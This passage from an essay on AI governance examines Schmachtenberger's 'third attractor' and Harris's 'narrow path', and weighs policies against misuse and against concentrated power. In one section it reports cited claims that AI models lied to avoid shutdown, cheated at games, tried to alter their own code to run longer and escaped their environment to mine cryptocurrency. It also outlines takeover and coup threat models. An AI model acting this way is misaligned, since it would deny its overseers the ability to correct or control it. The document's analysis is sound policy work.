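Many critics complain that the proposal is vague. The anthropologist Christopher Kavanagh and the psychologist Matthew Browne devoted an episode of their podcast, Decoding the Gurus, to a conversation about "sensemaking" between Schmachtenberger and two associates. The notes to the episode, *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall* (2022), compare defining the term to stapling a jellyfish to a wall. The criticism was aimed at sensemaking, but it also applies to the third attractor, which depends on better sensemaking.

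A commenter on the EA Forum post *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective* asked for a more useful approach that pairs particular problems with particular solutions, gives evidence for each, and has a straightforward mechanism and feedback to show whether it is working. A commenter on another Forum post, *The root cause*, similarly argued that one solution to five problems is less likely to exist than several specialized ones.

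Even people sympathetic to the metacrisis idea disagree about where to begin. According to Wilberg, Rufus Pollock and Rosie Bell trace the crisis to modern beliefs about progress, individualism and separation from nature, which they consider more fundamental than the traps Schmachtenberger emphasizes. The writer Jonathan Rowson doubts that anyone can change whole systems at the scale reformers hope for.

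One reply is that it makes sense to set out the requirements before designing the solution. The institute goes further and argues that no detailed plan could exist, because the world keeps changing and nobody can know all the relevant facts. Life suggests that change might begin without one, through small groups that work well ("islands of coherence") and could tip the larger system into a better equilibrium. Schmachtenberger told Rutt something similar in 2019, when he imagined outsiders copying a better society.

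This outlines a mechanism, but it does not explain why the islands would grow. People might copy a community with better schools or happier citizens, but they have much less reason to copy one that gave up a powerful weapon, at least while their rivals keep theirs. Schmachtenberger has therefore described what a third valley would look like without showing that one exists.

### Who would enforce the rules?

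If the order needs an enforcer, it seems to bring back the central power that Schmachtenberger fears. The best reply is that competitors can sometimes enforce an agreement on each other. Each of the two AI developers in the earlier table gets 3 per round if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. Suppose each holds back until it catches the other racing, then races in every round after that. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives the next round compared with the present one.

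- Holding back for ever is worth 3 / (1 − *d*).
- Racing is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Holding back is worth more whenever *d* is above 1/3, so developers that care enough about the future can keep the agreement without anyone to fine cheaters. If cheating takes *k* rounds to discover, *d* to the power *k* must be above 1/3. The agreement can therefore survive a delay of ten rounds when *d* is 0.9, but only three when *d* is 0.7.

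The Montreal Protocol used a similar method. Its members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join even though no world government could force them. The inspectors and customs officers who enforce such rules hold some power, but they do not need to watch everyone.

Mutual enforcement has two serious limits. It fails if, before anyone notices, a cheater can gain a lead so large that retaliation no longer hurts, and many people in the AI race expect the winner's lead to be that large. It also works only against parties that have something to lose. A lone terrorist who is willing to die does not care about losing future cooperation, so an order without a central enforcer would still need another way to control access to the most dangerous materials and tools.

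### Would it come in time?

Cultural change usually takes decades, and AI may not allow that long, as another commenter on *The root cause* argued. The commenter, who had once been more positive about the sensemaking movement, wished that the conversation had started a decade or two earlier. The institute rejects the common hope that a crisis will make people change, because the 11 September attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic did not have that effect.

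Schmachtenberger's defenders could reply that governments can act before a whole culture changes. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol two years later without a cultural enlightenment first. Harris likewise thinks the immediate need is for everyone to know that everyone else finds the present course unacceptable. Consultations like Taiwan's can also find points of agreement within weeks.

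The reply makes quick action more plausible but weakens the case for the wider remedy. If governments can control the most urgent dangers through narrow agreements, humanity does not need a new culture to survive the next few years. It might still need one later to keep the agreements in force and deal with unforeseen dangers. But then the narrow agreements have to come first, and Schmachtenberger has said much less about how to get them.

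## What does the idea change in debates over AI governance?

In a TED talk in April 2025, Tristan Harris linked each of the two bad outcomes to a position on AI policy. Under the first, "Let It Rip", developers publish their models, governments deregulate, and every business, laboratory and sixteen-year-old gets the newest AI. He expects this to cause chaos, because fraud, hacking and dangerous biology would spread along with the benefits. Under the second, "Lock It Down", only a few trusted companies or states have the strongest systems. He expects this to end in dystopia, and asks who could be trusted with a million times more power than everybody else. He recommends a "narrow path" between the two, on which people's responsibility grows with their power over AI.

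The narrow path in Tristan Harris's talk is very close to Schmachtenberger's third attractor. Schmachtenberger is described as a friend and mentor of Harris on the page for the 2021 episode of Your Undivided Attention. In an interview published by The Singju Post (2026), Harris credited the term "third attractor" to Schmachtenberger and used it as another name for the narrow path, though this does not prove that he took the talk's argument from Schmachtenberger.

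Harris wants wider awareness of the risks. To avoid chaos, he would also restrict manipulative AI companions for children and introduce product liability, which he thinks would make open-source developers more responsible. To avoid dystopia, he would campaign worldwide against pervasive surveillance and protect whistleblowers, some of whom have given up millions of dollars in stock options to warn the public.

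He calls such steps simple and uncontroversial, but that is also their weakness, because none of them settles who may train or release the most powerful models, the question the two axes are about. Liability comes closest, since it lets anyone publish a model but makes them pay for any harm it causes. It would do little about a catastrophe, because no company could pay for damage on that scale.

In the 2026 interview, Harris went further and suggested an inspection regime like the one for nuclear material. Training a leading model takes a large cluster of advanced chips, and a few American allies dominate their supply, so inspectors could monitor data centres, and chips could report their own location. His interviewer, Chris Williamson, objected that developers may soon need far less computing power, and that people who gain power almost never give it back. Harris accepted that the first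 might become true. He replied to the second that any centralized power must have permanent checks and democratic oversight, which repeats the requirement for a third attractor but doesn't explain how to meet it.

### AI that nobody controls

Harris also points out that both axes assume somebody can control the AI. In the talk he mentions models that lied to avoid being shut down, cheated when they expected to lose a game, and tried to change their own code to run longer. By 2026 he was citing an Alibaba study. By his account, AI systems in the study broke out of their environment and mined cryptocurrency without being told to.

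The two axes leave out this danger because they show only how widely people share the power. A government that confined advanced AI to one laboratory would keep it away from terrorists, but the laboratory could still lose control of the system. Centralization might help in another way, since a developer without rivals can spend longer on safety. Schmachtenberger includes autonomous AI among his catastrophic risks, but he describes catastrophe as the result of dangerous capabilities spreading, and an AI can escape human control even when only one company has it.

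People could also lose control without an AI escaping. In the same interview, Harris described "gradual disempowerment", in which companies, armies and governments replace one human decision-maker after another with AI because it does the job better by some narrow measure. He combined this with the "intelligence curse", an idea from the writer Luke Drago. A government that gets its revenue from oil has less reason to invest in its people's health and education, and the same might be true of one that gets its revenue from data centres. Workers who are no longer needed cannot strike, so they would lose political influence along with their wages. The comparison with oil does not make this inevitable, because Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it kept them.

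The list of dangers Harris gave on The Great Simplification in March 2026 is more useful for policy than the two axes. He treated misuse, surveillance, concentrated power, job losses and loss of control as separate problems, so a measure can count as progress on one even if it does nothing for the others.

### Does the field neglect tyranny?

Schmachtenberger offers little detailed policy. In his 2023 conversation with Hagens, he mostly explained why competition makes AI dangerous. Three years later, Harris quoted him as saying that the choice is "enlightenment or bust", which is too general to guide legislation.

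Jonah Wilberg's essay *Metacrisis as a framework for AI governance*, which grew out of a talk, tries to draw out the practical implications. In the slides for the talk, *Metacrisis and AI governance*, Wilberg (2025) goes through five of Schmachtenberger's ideas and marks three as already well known in AI governance: the range of catastrophic threats, the competitive traps behind them, and the prominence of AI. He considers the third attractor a useful addition, along with the view of civilization as a system misaligned with human values.

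His main criticism concerns priorities. People in AI governance work on treaties, industry standards, tests of dangerous capabilities and persuading politicians. Wilberg sees all this as an effort to avoid the "uncoordinated attractor", his name for catastrophe, and wants the field to give equal attention to the "authoritarian attractor". He suggests three areas to expand:

- AI advisers that help governments and the public make better decisions
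- "cooperative AI", which helps people as well as machines to cooperate
- research on how a small group could use AI, or the institutions set up to govern it, to take power

Wilberg does not count papers, staff or funding, so he has not shown how neglected the second danger is. He acknowledges that all three of his suggestions build on work others had already begun. How much attention each danger deserves depends on how likely and how bad it is, and on how much further work would help, so the two may not deserve equal attention. The essay is more convincing as a reminder that a measure against one danger can increase the other.

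A college teacher who replied in the forum thread *Metacrisis and AI governance* questioned the larger claim that civilization is misaligned. He argued that calling a system misaligned requires a standard of proper alignment, and asked whether any past civilization had met it. Wilberg said he shared the hesitation about the word "civilization" and had changed it to "global system" in the written version. That change avoids the question of which civilization he means but leaves the standard undefined. The teacher also saw the two bad attractors as connected, because competition between countries drives each country to centralize power at home.

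### How AI could concentrate power

Several works from 2025 support Wilberg's concern and show that researchers were already addressing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines AI systems that companies use internally before releasing them, or never release. A company could use such systems to acquire cyberweapons and intelligence analysis that rival a state's, without the democratic checks that constrain a state. It might gain power unintentionally as the government came to depend on its systems, or a few people might stage a coup, using AI in place of the many accomplices they would once have needed.

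*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the risk of automated armies and bureaucracies that stay loyal to whoever commands them. An enemy who hacked an automated army could take it over, so poor cybersecurity can concentrate power as well as cause chaos.

The same work explains how a small economic lead could become a large one. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that is 10% ahead stays 10% ahead. If the growth rate keeps rising, the percentage gap widens even when both countries follow the same path. As a hypothetical example, a follower's output after *t* years might be 100 / (10 − *t*), with the leader one year further along the same curve.

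| Year | Follower's output | Leader's output | Leader's output as a multiple of follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 8.5 | 66.7 | 200 | 3 |

No economy could follow this curve to the end, because the leader's output would become infinite in year 9. But the example shows how a one-year lead could turn into dominance without any theft, coup or emergency law.

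In Schmachtenberger's account, people usually accept central control to prevent a catastrophe. But if the AI race itself produces a dominant power, a government could reject every form of AI regulation and still end up with dystopian control.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise distinguishes two routes to concentrated power. Companies gain power through self-reinforcing advantages in data and computing, while states gain it through surveillance and automated administration, which democracies are also investing in. The corporate route resembles the "tech feudalism" Schmachtenberger warned of in 2021.

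Some strategists want a coalition of democracies to win the AI race and then press everyone else to stop. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that whoever controlled the winning system could use it for a "snap coup" against the coalition's own institutions. It quotes a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who imagine one person seizing power with the help of millions of superintelligent AI systems. The coalition plan would end the race by creating the unchecked enforcer that Schmachtenberger fears.

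*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that concentrated influence alone does not amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the means of correcting it fail. Harris skips both steps when he goes straight from "Lock It Down" to dystopia. The research on coups explains much of the first step, but the second depends on details such as who commands the automated forces and whether a court or parliament can still overrule that commander.

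### Three policies and two dangers

These questions help compare three broad policies. The first is to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The second is to let a company or a state restrict access. The third is defensive acceleration, which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies such as air filtering against epidemics and provably secure software, which protect people without putting anyone in charge of them.

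| Policy | Effect on misuse | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Attackers get the model too, and nobody can recall it | Users depend less on a few suppliers, but the suppliers keep their data centres |
| Restricted access | The holder can refuse or monitor users, unless somebody steals the model | The holder gains an advantage over everyone else |
| Defensive acceleration | Attacks fail more often, whoever has the AI | Demand for surveillance falls, but existing monopolies remain |

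Releasing AI models openly spreads the ability to do harm more evenly than it spreads power. A criminal may need only one copy of a model, while a group trying to balance the power of a large company or a state needs enough chips to run millions of copies and train the next version. Open models still limit the concentration of power to some extent, because researchers can study them without permission and a small country can keep using one after a foreign supplier cuts it off.

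If access to the best AI is restricted, the risks depend largely on who controls it. A state already has police and an army, so controlling the best AI adds to the power it can use against its citizens. A company has no army, but voters cannot remove its managers.

Companies and governments can restrain each other, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude, its AI, would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the majority accepted that the company's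 influence over its own models was a security risk. A court in California had earlier found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

Defensive acceleration is the policy closest to a third attractor, because better defences reduce the danger and also weaken the case for mass surveillance. It fails where attackers have a lasting advantage, and it does little about a company or government that already dominates. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considered a stronger measure in case liability rules prove too weak. Chips in large data centres would run only while several international bodies kept signing a weekly approval. Each approval would cover every chip, so the bodies could shut down all of them but not just an opponent's. They would still hold great power, but it would be hard to use for persecution.

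### The release of Claude Mythos

A recent case shows how the same decision can affect the two dangers differently. The reading that follows is not Schmachtenberger's or Harris's.

Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes how Anthropic's leaders feared that the company's Mythos model could defeat existing cybersecurity. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the model helped find those flaws.

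The restriction kept the model from most attackers while defenders repaired their systems. If seven months is roughly how long competitors need to catch up, such a head start is useful but short. The restriction also let one company, Anthropic, decide which organizations could protect themselves first, while the rest had to wait, however badly they needed help.

In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards, including a system that sends some requests to a weaker model. The release let many more people use the technology, which reduced the first recipients' advantage. But Anthropic still decided which requests were too dangerous, and it had to screen what its customers asked for. Releasing the weights openly would have removed that control and any reliable way to keep the safeguards in place.

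In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. Restricting one company's model doesn't stop attackers from using open models, and the resale shows that criminals can also get around controls on customers.

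The restriction in April may still have been right, since the attacks might have been worse if Mythos had been freely available. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. That is good evidence for Buterin's approach, at least against present attacks, and a reason to doubt that this wave calls for broad surveillance.

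### Pacing or capture?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require the companies building the most advanced models to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

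Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The argument about multipolar traps would predict such a small effect when one competitor slows down alone, and the small effect is a reason to prefer a rule that binds all competitors.

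Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its regulator and uses the rules for its own benefit. In September, Hidden Forces' *Will AI Really Kill Us All?* (2026) had already discussed the danger that companies use safety warnings for this purpose.

The charge is plausible for some parts of the plan. Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than new competitors, and they may know more than the officials who write the tests. The power to block training is the most dangerous part politically, because a government could use it against a company that refused to help with surveillance. Amodei's company would be an obvious target, given its dispute with the Pentagon.

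Other parts would work against concentration. Evaluators inside a laboratory could notice if managers were secretly using a powerful model for their own ends, the danger that *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes. The waiting period would slow a leading laboratory's use of each model to extend its lead. But if the waiting period applied only in the United States, it would also help Chinese competitors catch up, which would make it hard to keep in place.

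Sacks's objection also has to be weighed against the concentration of power that would remain without the plan, since a handful of companies already own the chips and data centres. Congress could keep the protection against catastrophe and reduce the risk of capture by choosing evaluators whom the companies do not pay, requiring officials to publish their reasons for blocking a training run, letting a court overrule them quickly, and making the law expire unless a later Congress renews it.
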